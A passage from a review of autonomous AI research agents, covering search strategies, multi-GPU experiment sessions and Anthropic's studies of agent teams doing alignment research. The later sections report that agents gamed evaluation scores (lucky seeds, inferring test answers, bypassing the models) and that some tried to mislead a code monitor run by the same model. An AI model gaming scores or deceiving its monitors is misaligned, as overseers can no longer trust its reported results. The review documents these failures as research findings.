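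*TraceML* (2026) separates recovering a lost score from returning to an earlier approach. OpenAI's agent Codex recovered from 89% of its setbacks, and the agents as a group did at least as well as people on this measure. But the agents almost never went back to an earlier solution, and instead repaired whatever they were working on.

The same preference for small changes appears when agents supervise a training run together. In *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded 131 proposals in one run, and the system carried out 20 of them. All 20 refined the existing training method, and none of the three proposals to redesign the learning rule was carried out. The agents ranked proposals partly by risk and by how easily they could undo them, so the selection process may have removed the bold ideas.

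### Keeping more than one version

Tree search stores every experiment as a node in a tree, linked to the version it came from, and lets the agent start the next experiment from any node. Most programs choose the node using a formula that combines each node's score with a bonus for nodes they have rarely tried.

Choosing by score mixes up the quality of an idea with the quality of its first implementation, as Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*. An untuned transformer can score below a well-tuned older network, so the search keeps improving the older network and never tests a tuned transformer. In their system, ARTS, a language model reads the code and logs of earlier experiments, judges whether a poor result came from a bad idea or a bad implementation, and then picks the node to build on.

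ARTS did best on 16 of 22 tasks, and its average normalised score was 15.3% higher than the leading alternatives. On a language-modelling task with a starting loss of 4.673, ARTS reached 3.827 and an agent that followed a single line of experiments reached 3.986. AIRA, a tree search that chose by score, never improved on the starting point, so using a tree doesn't guarantee better results. ARTS also uses separate models for ideas and for code, and it draws ideas at random from a list so that it doesn't always test the first one the model generates. Some of its advantage may come from these features rather than from reading the logs.

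Evolutionary search, which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use, makes each new version by changing one from an archive or combining two. GEAR, the program that stored the failed nine-layer model, works this way. It reserves places in its archive for the version with the best score, one that uses little memory and one that differs from the rest. Jeddi and colleagues ran 100 five-minute experiments with each of three GEAR variants and with ordinary autoresearch. Autoresearch made 97% of its progress in the first 25 experiments and none after the fiftieth, finishing at 0.98232 bits per byte. The three variants finished lower, at 0.98001, 0.97914 and 0.97658, and all were still improving in the last quarter. The best variant could also rewrite its own rules for choosing what to combine.

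These differences are much larger than the 0.00012 that GEAR treats as a tie between two versions. But each figure comes from a single search, and two searches by the same agent can reach very different results. The result supports using archives but doesn't show how large the benefit would usually be.

It is also unclear whether variety itself helps. In *LEVI* (2026), the best score on one scheduling problem was 50.4 with a more varied archive and 49.3 with a less varied one. On a second scheduling problem, every good solution belonged to the same family, however the program measured variety.

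### Greedy search in fair comparisons

Most of these systems differ in far more than their search rule, so a better result may come from a better code editor or a stronger language model. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by giving six agents the same language model, the same editor and 100 experiments per run. They ran each agent three times on each of 18 research tasks, for 324 runs in total. They then used a held-out test to score the best version each agent produced.

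Autoresearch achieved an average normalised improvement of 0.192. The AI Scientist's second version, a much more complicated tree search, achieved 0.193. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178, with AIRA joint last. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried barely correlated with its final result. Agents did slightly better when they moved further from the starting code and kept to a few directions.

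Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well where many small changes help and stalls where few do. When they divided the tasks this way, autoresearch came first on the tasks with many opportunities and sixth of seven on the others. They built the seventh agent to test this idea. It starts greedily, and when the score stops improving, it branches out from several of the best versions so far. Its average of 0.208 is encouraging, but they designed it after seeing how the other agents had done on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

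*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) makes a stronger case for the simple rule. On four small tuning tasks, more elaborate methods brought no benefit and used two to three times as many evaluations. One of them was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a local optimum. It accepts a loss of size d with probability e^(−d/T), and the "temperature" T falls during the search, so large losses become less likely to be accepted. Li argues that escaping is unnecessary when a language model makes the proposals, because it suggests sensible settings that tend to lie around the same optimum.

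On a cancer-classification task, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy and simulated annealing 94.1%, a difference of two patients among the 114 test cases. Li's searches also ended after a few rounds, and most of the gain came from the first proposal. These results support greedy search for quick tuning, but they are weak evidence about overnight runs, such as the one in the GEAR study where autoresearch stalled at the fiftieth experiment.

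### Restarts and bold ideas

A stuck agent can also start again. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) had coding agents speed up a particle physics program. A second run from the same intermediate version tried a different sequence of ideas and ended with faster code. The two runs had unequal budgets, but the result shows how much can depend on the sequence an agent happens to try.

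Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more computing did not close the gap. Each run stayed within a small region of possible solutions, which they call an idea basin. To counter this, they periodically split the run into several copies, each of which keeps the files and results but starts with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the highest-scoring copy.

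Over 13 tasks with equal compute, this beat a single long run by 66% and the best of several independent runs by 44%. The percentages are based on scores rescaled between a minimum and a maximum, which can make modest differences look large. The second comparison is more informative because the independent runs also had several chances. It suggests that an agent's own conversation helps keep it in the basin, and that clearing the conversation while saving the work is better than starting from nothing.

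Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, let the results decide when to restart. They first compared four fixed methods on 12 programming tasks with 500 evaluations each, and none was best everywhere. Evolutionary search did well where many edits crashed. Beam search, which extends a whole group of leading versions in each round, was often the fastest starter. Their own method, fluid search, runs up to 64 greedy searches and gives the next evaluation to the one with the highest priority:

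priority = r + q + ½ √(ln(n + 1) / (m + 1))

Here r is the share of that search's last five evaluations that brought an improvement, q is its best score relative to the best found anywhere, n is the total number of evaluations so far, and m is the number this search has received. The last term therefore favours searches that have received relatively few evaluations. A search that stalls restarts from an archive of earlier versions.

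Yang and Cao averaged the best score so far over the whole budget, which rewards early progress as well as a good final result. Fluid search scored 0.780 and beam search, the best fixed method, scored 0.718. Picking the right fixed method for each task in advance would have scored 0.784. The design of fluid search drew on results from the same tasks, as did the design of Zou and colleagues' agent. Fluid search also depends on evaluations that take little time or compute. If an overnight loop divided 80 training runs among 64 searches, most searches would get only one run.

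With so few runs, it may be more practical to reserve some for bold ideas. Safdar and Saadeldin propose that every few experiments the agent should have to try a mechanism it has never used, however unlikely it seems to work, but they have not tested this. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) likewise argues that a run of failures should make the agent change its hypothesis rather than its parameters. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) instructs its agent to play a "crazy research scientist" who disdains hyperparameter tuning, and to ask itself once an hour, "Am I designing creative experiments, or just tweaking hyperparameters?"

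The ten-week study gives a reason to prefer a fixed quota to a reminder, since its agent wrote itself the right advice and then did not follow it. In the last phase, Safdar and Saadeldin required bold structural hypotheses and suggested five directions. The agent tried versions of all five, but only 12% of its hypotheses in that phase succeeded. The harder dataset probably explains part of the drop, but most runs set aside for bold ideas are still likely to fail.

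## Running many experiments at once

An agent with several GPUs can run experiments in waves, starting a group at the same time and reading all the results before choosing the next group. Waves raise throughput but give the agent fewer chances to learn from results before choosing what to run next. An agent that runs 700 experiments one at a time can use earlier results to choose every one except the first. In waves of 12, it chooses only about 58 times (700 ÷ 12), and it picks each experiment without knowing how the other eleven in the wave will turn out.

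### What a grid reveals

Waves suit factorial designs, which test every combination of a few settings. In the invented example of the learning rate and warm-up, each change alone made the score (in bits per byte) worse, but the two together improved it. Adding batch size as a third setting gives eight combinations, with two values for each setting, and eight GPUs can test them all in one wave.

| | Full batch | Half batch |
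|---|---|---|
| Normal learning rate, no warm-up | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Normal learning rate, warm-up | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| High learning rate, no warm-up | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| High learning rate, warm-up | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The main effect of a change is the average score with it minus the average score without it. For the half batch, that is the average of the right-hand column minus the average of the left, or −0.004. For warm-up, it is −0.0065. Each of the three main effects is calculated from all eight runs.

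Suppose scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of σ. An average of four runs has a variance of σ²/4, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of σ²/2. An agent that changes one setting at a time needs four versions of the code, the original and one for each of the three changes. With one run of each, the difference between a changed version and the original has a variance of 2σ². Reducing this to σ²/2 takes four runs of each version, or 16 in all, so the grid gives the same precision with half as many runs.

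The grid also reveals interactions. Warm-up raises the score by 0.002 at the normal learning rate but lowers it by 0.015 at the high one. The 16 one-at-a-time runs would miss this because none of them combines two changes. The agent would reject both warm-up and the high learning rate, with more confidence than before. The interaction also makes warm-up's main effect of −0.0065 misleading, since warm-up doesn't have that effect at either learning rate.

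Full grids soon become too large, since ten settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset, but it leaves some effects impossible to tell apart.

An agent doesn't need many GPUs to run a grid of experiments. In hopechong's thread, the commenter pbkhrv pointed out that an agent with one GPU could run the same 12 experiments in a row and wait until the end to decide what to do next. Another commenter, gwern, argued that sequential search should therefore match or beat parallel search for the same number of experiments, because it can always run the same experiments as a parallel batch and can also change course partway through. If an agent does worse in sequence, it is making poor use of the results it gets along the way.

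An asynchronous scheduler is a compromise between waves and sequential search. It gives each GPU a new experiment as soon as its last one ends, so no GPU has to wait for the slowest run in a wave. With 16 GPUs, each new experiment is chosen using all results except those of the 15 runs still in progress.

### Sixteen GPUs for eight hours

The best-known parallel session comes from SkyPilot, which develops an open-source tool of the same name for launching computing jobs on rented machines. In March 2026 SkyPilot gave Claude Code the autoresearch task and 16 GPUs (13 H100s and three newer H200s), and let it run for about eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments and got about 700 usable results. The rest crashed or were left in the queue. The score fell from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte, an improvement of 2.9%.

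SkyPilot divides the session into five phases, which the agent had not planned in advance.

| Phase | Experiments | Main subject | Score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | Batch size, optimiser settings, depth | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 560–700 | Optimiser | 0.974 | 0.001 |
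| 5 | 700–910 | Combinations of learning-rate settings | 0.974 | below 0.0001 per experiment |

About three-quarters of the improvement came in the first phase, from changes such as halving the batch size and reducing weight decay. Karpathy's agent had already found the smaller batch size using one GPU. Models with ten or more layers either crashed or did worse, because they completed too few training steps in five minutes.

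The result SkyPilot emphasises most came from the second phase, when the agent tested six transformer widths in one wave. Width is the number of values a transformer uses to represent each token. Wider models did better, and the agent settled on a width of 768 instead of 384. The wider model completed only about 1,060 training steps in five minutes, compared with 1,450 for the narrower one, but improved enough with each step to make up for the difference. A width of 896 was too slow.

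SkyPilot suggests that a sequential agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on. This is plausible, but SkyPilot didn't run a sequential agent to test it. It also claims that the extra width improved the result more than all the optimiser tuning combined. The table shows a gain of 0.004 in the phase that found the extra width and 0.022 in the phase before, so the claim can be true only if most of the earlier gain came from other changes, such as the batch size.

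The largest late improvement, about 0.001, came from changing one setting of Muon, the optimiser that adjusts most of the model's parameters. The agent found the better value by testing five in a single wave.

SkyPilot puts the session's cost at $9 for Claude and about $260 for the GPUs, at $2 to $2.30 per GPU-hour, though its documentation gives $300 for the GPUs. At the $3.49 per GPU-hour in *Athanor* (2026), a study of agents that research how to fine-tune language models, the same session would have cost about $450.

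### What the ninefold speed-up measures

SkyPilot reports that the parallel agent reached its best score in eight hours, nine times as fast as the 72 hours for a simulated sequential agent. The 72 hours were calculated by multiplying eight hours by the ratio of the two throughputs, about 90 experiments an hour to ten, which assumes that both agents need the same number of experiments. A real sequential agent might have needed fewer, because it could learn from every result, or might have got stuck and never reached 0.974. The ninefold figure therefore measures throughput and isn't evidence that parallel search makes better choices. SkyPilot also has an interest in the result, since its account of the session advertises the tool that the agent used.

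On the same assumption, the parallel agent used 128 GPU-hours to do what one GPU would have done in 72. A commenter in hopechong's thread, rfw300, called it half as efficient. The 700 usable runs account for 58 GPU-hours of training, or 46% of the total. Even if all 910 submissions had trained for the full five minutes, training would have taken up only 59% of the GPU-hours.

The GPUs probably spent some of the lost time waiting for the agent. To keep all 16 busy on a six-minute cycle, the agent had to supply a new experiment every 22 seconds, but SkyPilot estimates that editing the code for one takes about 30 seconds. Grids help because one decision can fill a dozen machines. The published instructions also tell the agent to submit each experiment without waiting for the result of the last. But they limit it to four machines at a time, so copying them unchanged will not reproduce the 16-GPU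 session.

Other systems have had the same problem. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), two GPUs cut the time per autoresearch experiment by a factor of only 1.52, and four by a factor of 2.18, because the language model's reasoning took just as long. These figures suggest that roughly 30% of the original cycle time did not shrink. If that part stayed fixed, even an unlimited number of GPUs would make the work only three to four times as fast.

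Dividing the thinking among several agents can increase throughput. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that ten agents with different specialities completed 18.15 trials an hour, about 80% of ten times a single agent's rate. Ten identical agents reached 74%.

Adding agents doesn't help if the machines are badly organised. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a project with over a thousand agent sessions at once, agents had reserved every GPU and about five requests were waiting for each, yet the GPUs were only 13% busy. Each agent held its GPU while a CPU compiled its code. The project restarted with compilation moved outside the reserved time, along with several other improvements, and the same GPUs then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour.

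Longer jobs also reduce the problem. In *Athanor*, jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, though the GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the hours. Only 26 of 500 jobs failed. The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and most of the rest waiting for jobs. SkyPilot's 46% includes only successful training, so the difference between the two systems is smaller than the difference between 93% and 46%.

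The number of GPUs is therefore a poor guide to how many experiments to expect. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes another project that used 16 H100s to run 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video over 27 days. That is about one experiment per GPU-hour, compared with 5.5 usable results per GPU-hour in SkyPilot's session.

### When a faster GPU improves the score

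After a few waves, SkyPilot's agent found that identical code scored about 0.005 lower (lower is better) on an H200 than on an H100. Each training step took 263 milliseconds on the H200 and 283 on the H100, so the model scored better on the H200 because it trained for about 8% more steps in the same five minutes.

This difference is larger than the gain credited to any phase after the first. SkyPilot notes that the score of 0.975 at the end of the third phase came from an H200 but doesn't name the GPU behind the earlier score of 0.977. If that was an H100, the change of GPU could explain the third phase's entire gain. If the starting score of 1.003 also came from an H100, hardware could account for up to 0.005 of the total improvement of 0.029, or about a sixth.

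Changing the machine sometimes changed the ranking too. One setting fixes how much of the peak learning rate remains at the end of training. A value of 3% sometimes beat 5% on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. SkyPilot's explanation is that a model trained for more steps benefits from a higher learning rate near the end. Chance may also have played a part, since 3% won only sometimes on the H100s.

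The simplest precaution is to record the GPU type with every score and compare only runs on the same type. An agent can also rerun the current best version on each type to get a baseline. Fixing the number of training steps instead of the training time would remove most of the hardware difference, but then a change that made training faster would not improve the score.

### Parallel and sequential search on equal budgets

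A fairer test gives both kinds of search the same total GPU time. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) did this with an asynchronous evolutionary search on 30 contests from Kaggle, a website for predictive modeling competitions, and scored the agent by its percentile on the human leaderboard. The search on eight GPUs was slightly behind the search on one GPU at first, while it built up a varied set of starting versions. It was 3.1 percentile points ahead after 24 GPU-hours (three hours of real time on eight GPUs) and 7.5 points ahead after 144 GPU-hours.

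gwern's argument would predict the opposite. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety, because several workers can modify the same version in different ways before anyone knows which change is best. A sequential agent could do this too, but apparently this one didn't. The evidence is moderately strong. The standard error of each average is between three and four points, so the early lead could easily be chance, although part of that error reflects differences between contests that affect both set-ups alike.

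The benefit of adding GPUs depended on sharing results. After 72 hours, agents on one GPU with a shared archive of earlier versions reached a score of 63.5. Agents on eight GPUs reached 76.0 with such an archive, but only 65.2 when they started afresh each time and couldn't see each other's work.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile P that N workers, each with its own GPU, reach in t hours:

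P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

Both logarithms flatten out, so adding workers or hours brings diminishing returns, and a mix of the two works best. For a fixed number of GPU-hours, the two terms should be equal, which makes the best number of workers proportional to the square root of the GPU-hours. For the 128 GPU-hours of SkyPilot's session, the formula gives a percentile of 65 for one GPU, 72 for eight and 71 for sixteen.

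These predictions apply to one system on Kaggle contests, and the fit covered at most eight workers and 72 hours. The best number of workers for the same budget falls from eight to four with a newer language model, which made most of its progress in the first few hours. The formula still suggests that moderate parallelism is worthwhile and that the exact number of GPUs matters little.

Cai and colleagues also tested their method, which alternates between a single run and parallel copies with empty conversations, against other approaches on equal budgets. On average, it did better than either one long run or the best of four separate runs. Under their schedule, the parallel copies used about 72% of the budget, but every round after the first built on earlier work. They also tested the two parts of the method separately on 11 of their 13 tasks. On a scale from zero to one, a single run scored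 0.45, clearing the conversation alone scored 0.55, splitting into parallel copies alone scored 0.57, and doing both scored 0.71.

The single long run did best on one task, a code-breaking problem, where it averaged 155, compared with 145 for the alternating method and 141 for the best of four. Some problems may need a longer line of work than parallel trials allow.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which used Karpathy's own task, is harder to interpret. It compared a single agent with three workers that proposed changes independently. The workers did better early on and found seven improvements in 50 rounds, while the single agent soon reached a plateau. But the comparison was by round, and the workers could have up to four training runs per round while the single agent had one. All the runs took place one after another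 on the same GPU, so the study measures the effect of proposing changes in parallel, not of running experiments in parallel.

It also shows that separate workers don't guarantee varied ideas. Over several rounds, the workers kept shrinking the model's feedforward layers, from 4 times the model's width to 0.75 times, and neglected other parts of the design.

A common problem with waves is that several changes may each beat the current best but conflict when combined. Shen and colleagues address this with another agent that merges the successful changes and tests the result. The merged version replaces the current best only if it also beats the best single change.

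### Screening ideas with short runs

Parallel machines also make it practical to screen many ideas in short runs and reserve longer runs for the best. Karpathy's agent selected changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then tested them together on a 24-layer one.

The standard algorithm for more than two stages is successive halving. It gives every candidate a short run, drops the worse half, doubles the run length for the rest and repeats. Starting with 16 candidates, the schedule is:

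| Round | Candidates | Minutes each | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

The total is 400 GPU-minutes, compared with 1,280 for running all 16 candidates for 80 minutes. Later rounds use fewer GPUs, so an agent with 16 GPUs needs other experiments to run on the idle ones.

SkyPilot's agent devised a simpler version. It tested ten or more ideas at a time on the H100s and repeated the best two or three on the H200s. The second stage used faster machines rather than longer runs, but it still exposed the learning-rate setting that won only on the slower H100s. SkyPilot stresses that nobody told the agent to do this. A commenter in hopechong's thread replied that the technique is so common that the language model's training data surely included it.

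Successive halving fails when short runs rank ideas differently from long ones, because it drops slow methods before their advantage appears. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an idea that it might have dropped. Their agent was training a model to predict magnetic interactions between atoms. When the agent had the model also predict the atoms' electric charges, the score got worse. The agent read the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and that the error was still falling. It then trained a larger model for longer, which scored well enough for a bronze medal, and later versions reached gold. Because the model's size changed along with the training time, longer training may not account for all of the improvement.

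The danger is greater for autoresearch, which doesn't test changes in longer runs unless the user adds that stage. A commenter named herf asked how anyone could tell from five-minute runs whether a change that speeds up early learning also limits the model's eventual quality. gwern suggested fitting a curve to each run's progress, extrapolating it, and occasionally reviving a rejected candidate for a longer run. Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, repeats the procedure with several first-round lengths in case the shortest is misleading. A user can also check whether the short runs are too short by running a few rejected ideas at full length and seeing whether they often beat the promoted ones.

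### Modal's night of screening

Modal, a company that rents out computing power, reports a session that more clearly divided runs needing little compute from those needing a lot. Its agent worked on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to make the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and runs on eight H100s in under ten minutes. In 15 hours, the agent ran 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours.

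The agent began with four small runs to check that all the code worked, which gave a starting score of 1.42 bits per byte. It then ran about 40 experiments at once, each on one GPU, and finished them in 36 minutes. About 27 more focused on the most promising model sizes and learning rates. This screening stage included 60% of the session's experiments but used only 14 GPU-hours, or 6% of the total, and brought the score down to 1.34.

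The agent promoted the five best set-ups to eight GPUs each, and the score fell to 1.14. This drop was two-thirds of the session's improvement, but each run used eight times as many GPUs, so the drop is weak evidence that the agent chose well. Modal reports no full-scale runs of rejected set-ups, so it is unclear whether the five best set-ups on one GPU were also the best on eight.

The larger runs exposed a fault that the small tests had missed. Fitting the model into 16 megabytes requires quantization, which stores its parameters with less precision. This step ran on a CPU and took more than 45 minutes. The agent kept extending the time limit, eventually to two hours, but every run still timed out. It lost five and a half hours and over 60 GPU-hours, a quarter of the session's total, before it rewrote the step to run on a GPU. The next experiment finished in 52 minutes. Running one set-up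 at the larger scale before the other four might have revealed the problem using less GPU time, though most of the waste came from repeatedly extending the time limit.

Three more rounds of five full-scale runs lowered the score to 1.1206. A final round of four reached only 1.1220, and the agent stopped.

Modal's claim of a fivefold speed-up, like SkyPilot's ninefold one, compares the session with a hypothetical run on a machine. Modal assumes that the five promoted runs took four hours together and would have taken twenty hours in sequence on one eight-GPU workstation. Running 40 GPUs for four hours would use 160 GPU-hours. After exploration and debugging, that would leave about four of the 238 GPU-hours for the final stage, which is too few for its twenty or so runs on eight GPUs each. Either the promoted runs took less than four hours or the GPUs were in use for only part of that time.

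## Several agents working on one problem

A single agent with sixteen GPUs makes all its decisions in one conversation, so if it settles on wider models, all sixteen GPUs may end up testing wider models. In a team, each agent has its own conversation and files, and can follow one idea while its teammates follow others. The team also needs a shared record of what everyone has tried. Without it, the agents repeat each other's experiments and miss each other's discoveries.

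Agents are likely to repeat each other's work because they are usually copies of one language model and tend to have the same ideas. Suppose nine agents each pick one of eleven approaches. If they pick at random, they cover about six approaches on average. If each agent has a 60% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise picks one of the other ten at random, they cover only about four on average, and five or six agents work on the favourite. A shared record helps agents avoid running the same experiment twice, but it can also make their choices more alike, since they can all see and copy the approach with the best score.

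### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested teams of agents on alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In the first of these studies, Wen and colleagues gave the agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, had studied it as an analogy for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the people and labels training examples, often wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels, and the researcher must find a training method that makes it outperform the weak model.

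The score is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's performance on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. A student that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

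The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues held back two other datasets, one on checking solutions to maths problems and the other on checking computer programs.

### Nine agents for five days

The team was nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment for writing and running code, and started with working versions of the known methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded copies of their code. They did not have the correct labels for the training or test data. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which scored them as often as the agents asked.

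The agents worked for a total of 800 out of a possible 1,080 hours over five days. Computing and the language model cost about $18,000. The agents' best method scored 0.97. Two of the authors had earlier spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.78 by estimating how reliable the teacher was on each example and combining its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, prefers B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

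(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the method leans towards A, against the teacher's label. After a round of training, it repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions.

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also built on the researchers' work, and the progress chart in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts every agent at the human score. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents' score of 0.97 is also the best of many attempts.

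Even so, these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference, because the best method also did well on the held-out datasets. It is reasonable to conclude that $18,000 of agent time produced a much better method than the published ones. We don't know how two people would have done with 800 hours and the freedom to invent new methods.

### Assigned directions and loss of variety

Each of the nine agents had a different starting direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much each training example counted. Wen and colleagues kept the directions vague and left the agents to come up with specific ideas. The researchers also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. That team improved more slowly and, according to Anthropic, finished with a score a little under 0.69, almost triple the human score.

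To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's current work:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is 3.17 bits when nine agents work in nine different families, 0.92 bits when six are in one family and three in another, and zero when all nine are in the same family. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the team with directions kept its variety.

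Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so part of the difference in scores may be due to chance. The result also means that the 0.97 was partly due to the people who chose the directions.

More detailed guidance made things worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were again about self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. During development, Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed workflow, in which every agent had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick check, train in full and analyse the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. If an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow rushed into full training, whereas agents without it first tested the assumption with a small experiment. Karpathy's loop is also a fixed workflow, but its runs take only five minutes,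 so there is less need for a smaller test first.

These comparisons come from development runs, not full-scale tests, but *Athanor* reports a similar experience. Early versions of that system had a form for every training recipe, an approval step for every experiment and a central scheduler. Its developers found that these constrained stronger agents more than they helped them.

Wen and colleagues also tried three ways of letting agents read each other's findings. Two, a keyword search and a more flexible search tool, required agents to know what to look for. The third, which copied all the findings into each agent's own files, worked best because agents could browse and come across results they would not have searched for.

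### Gaming the score and failing to transfer

When the agents could score their work on the test set without limit, it became a validation set, because they could keep whatever happened to score well. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score in the same ways.

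On the maths dataset, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding dataset, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both models. Agents also trained with many seeds and kept the luckiest result, or used small changes in the returned score to work out some of the test answers. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

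Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected, and the main results come from the chat dataset because it was harder to game. Some of the test data came from different sources than the training data, which should have exposed methods that worked only on one dataset. But on maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on this part of the test too.

Wen and colleagues then applied two ideas from the chat task to the maths and coding datasets, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for maths.

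A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise floor. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' "most effective method", but the full report identifies it as the method that combined the teacher's labels with the student's opinion, which had scored 0.78. The student's opinions on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the student had given reply A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the result would have been 0.42, and the method would have kept the teacher's label. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97, but it shows how a method can depend on a feature of the models and data used to develop it.

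### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic presents a larger study from August 2026 as building on this one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and falling for jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to do something harmful). For each behaviour, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a way to retrain a small open model to behave better.

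Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each of the team's five agents then read the survey, the forum and the leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Automated monitors checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored it, and the result went to the forum with a copy of the code. The agent then started a fresh session, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried. A team continued until its score stopped improving, or for at most 48 hours.

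The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result, calculated the share of it that the new method closed, and then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero. This discourages agents from improving one benchmark at the expense of another. A team that worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page) closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but its method scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

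On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, a different AI model invented new situations to provoke each failure, in conversations of one, three or five turns. The retrained models scored better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could not tune their methods to these tests.

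The retraining that produced these improvements also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general abilities, but their check used so few test questions that it caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Their abstract's claim of "largely preserving general capability" is therefore generous.

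In a week-long run with a stricter check, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted version scored 21.6.

They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number may be higher, because the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the same model approved their code and confirmed the cheating.

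One test came closer to real use than the earlier production trial. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent's best training data brought this early version to 65% on a combined measure of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised that measure, so the result may not extend to other kinds of misbehaviour.

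### Ideas from 28 researchers

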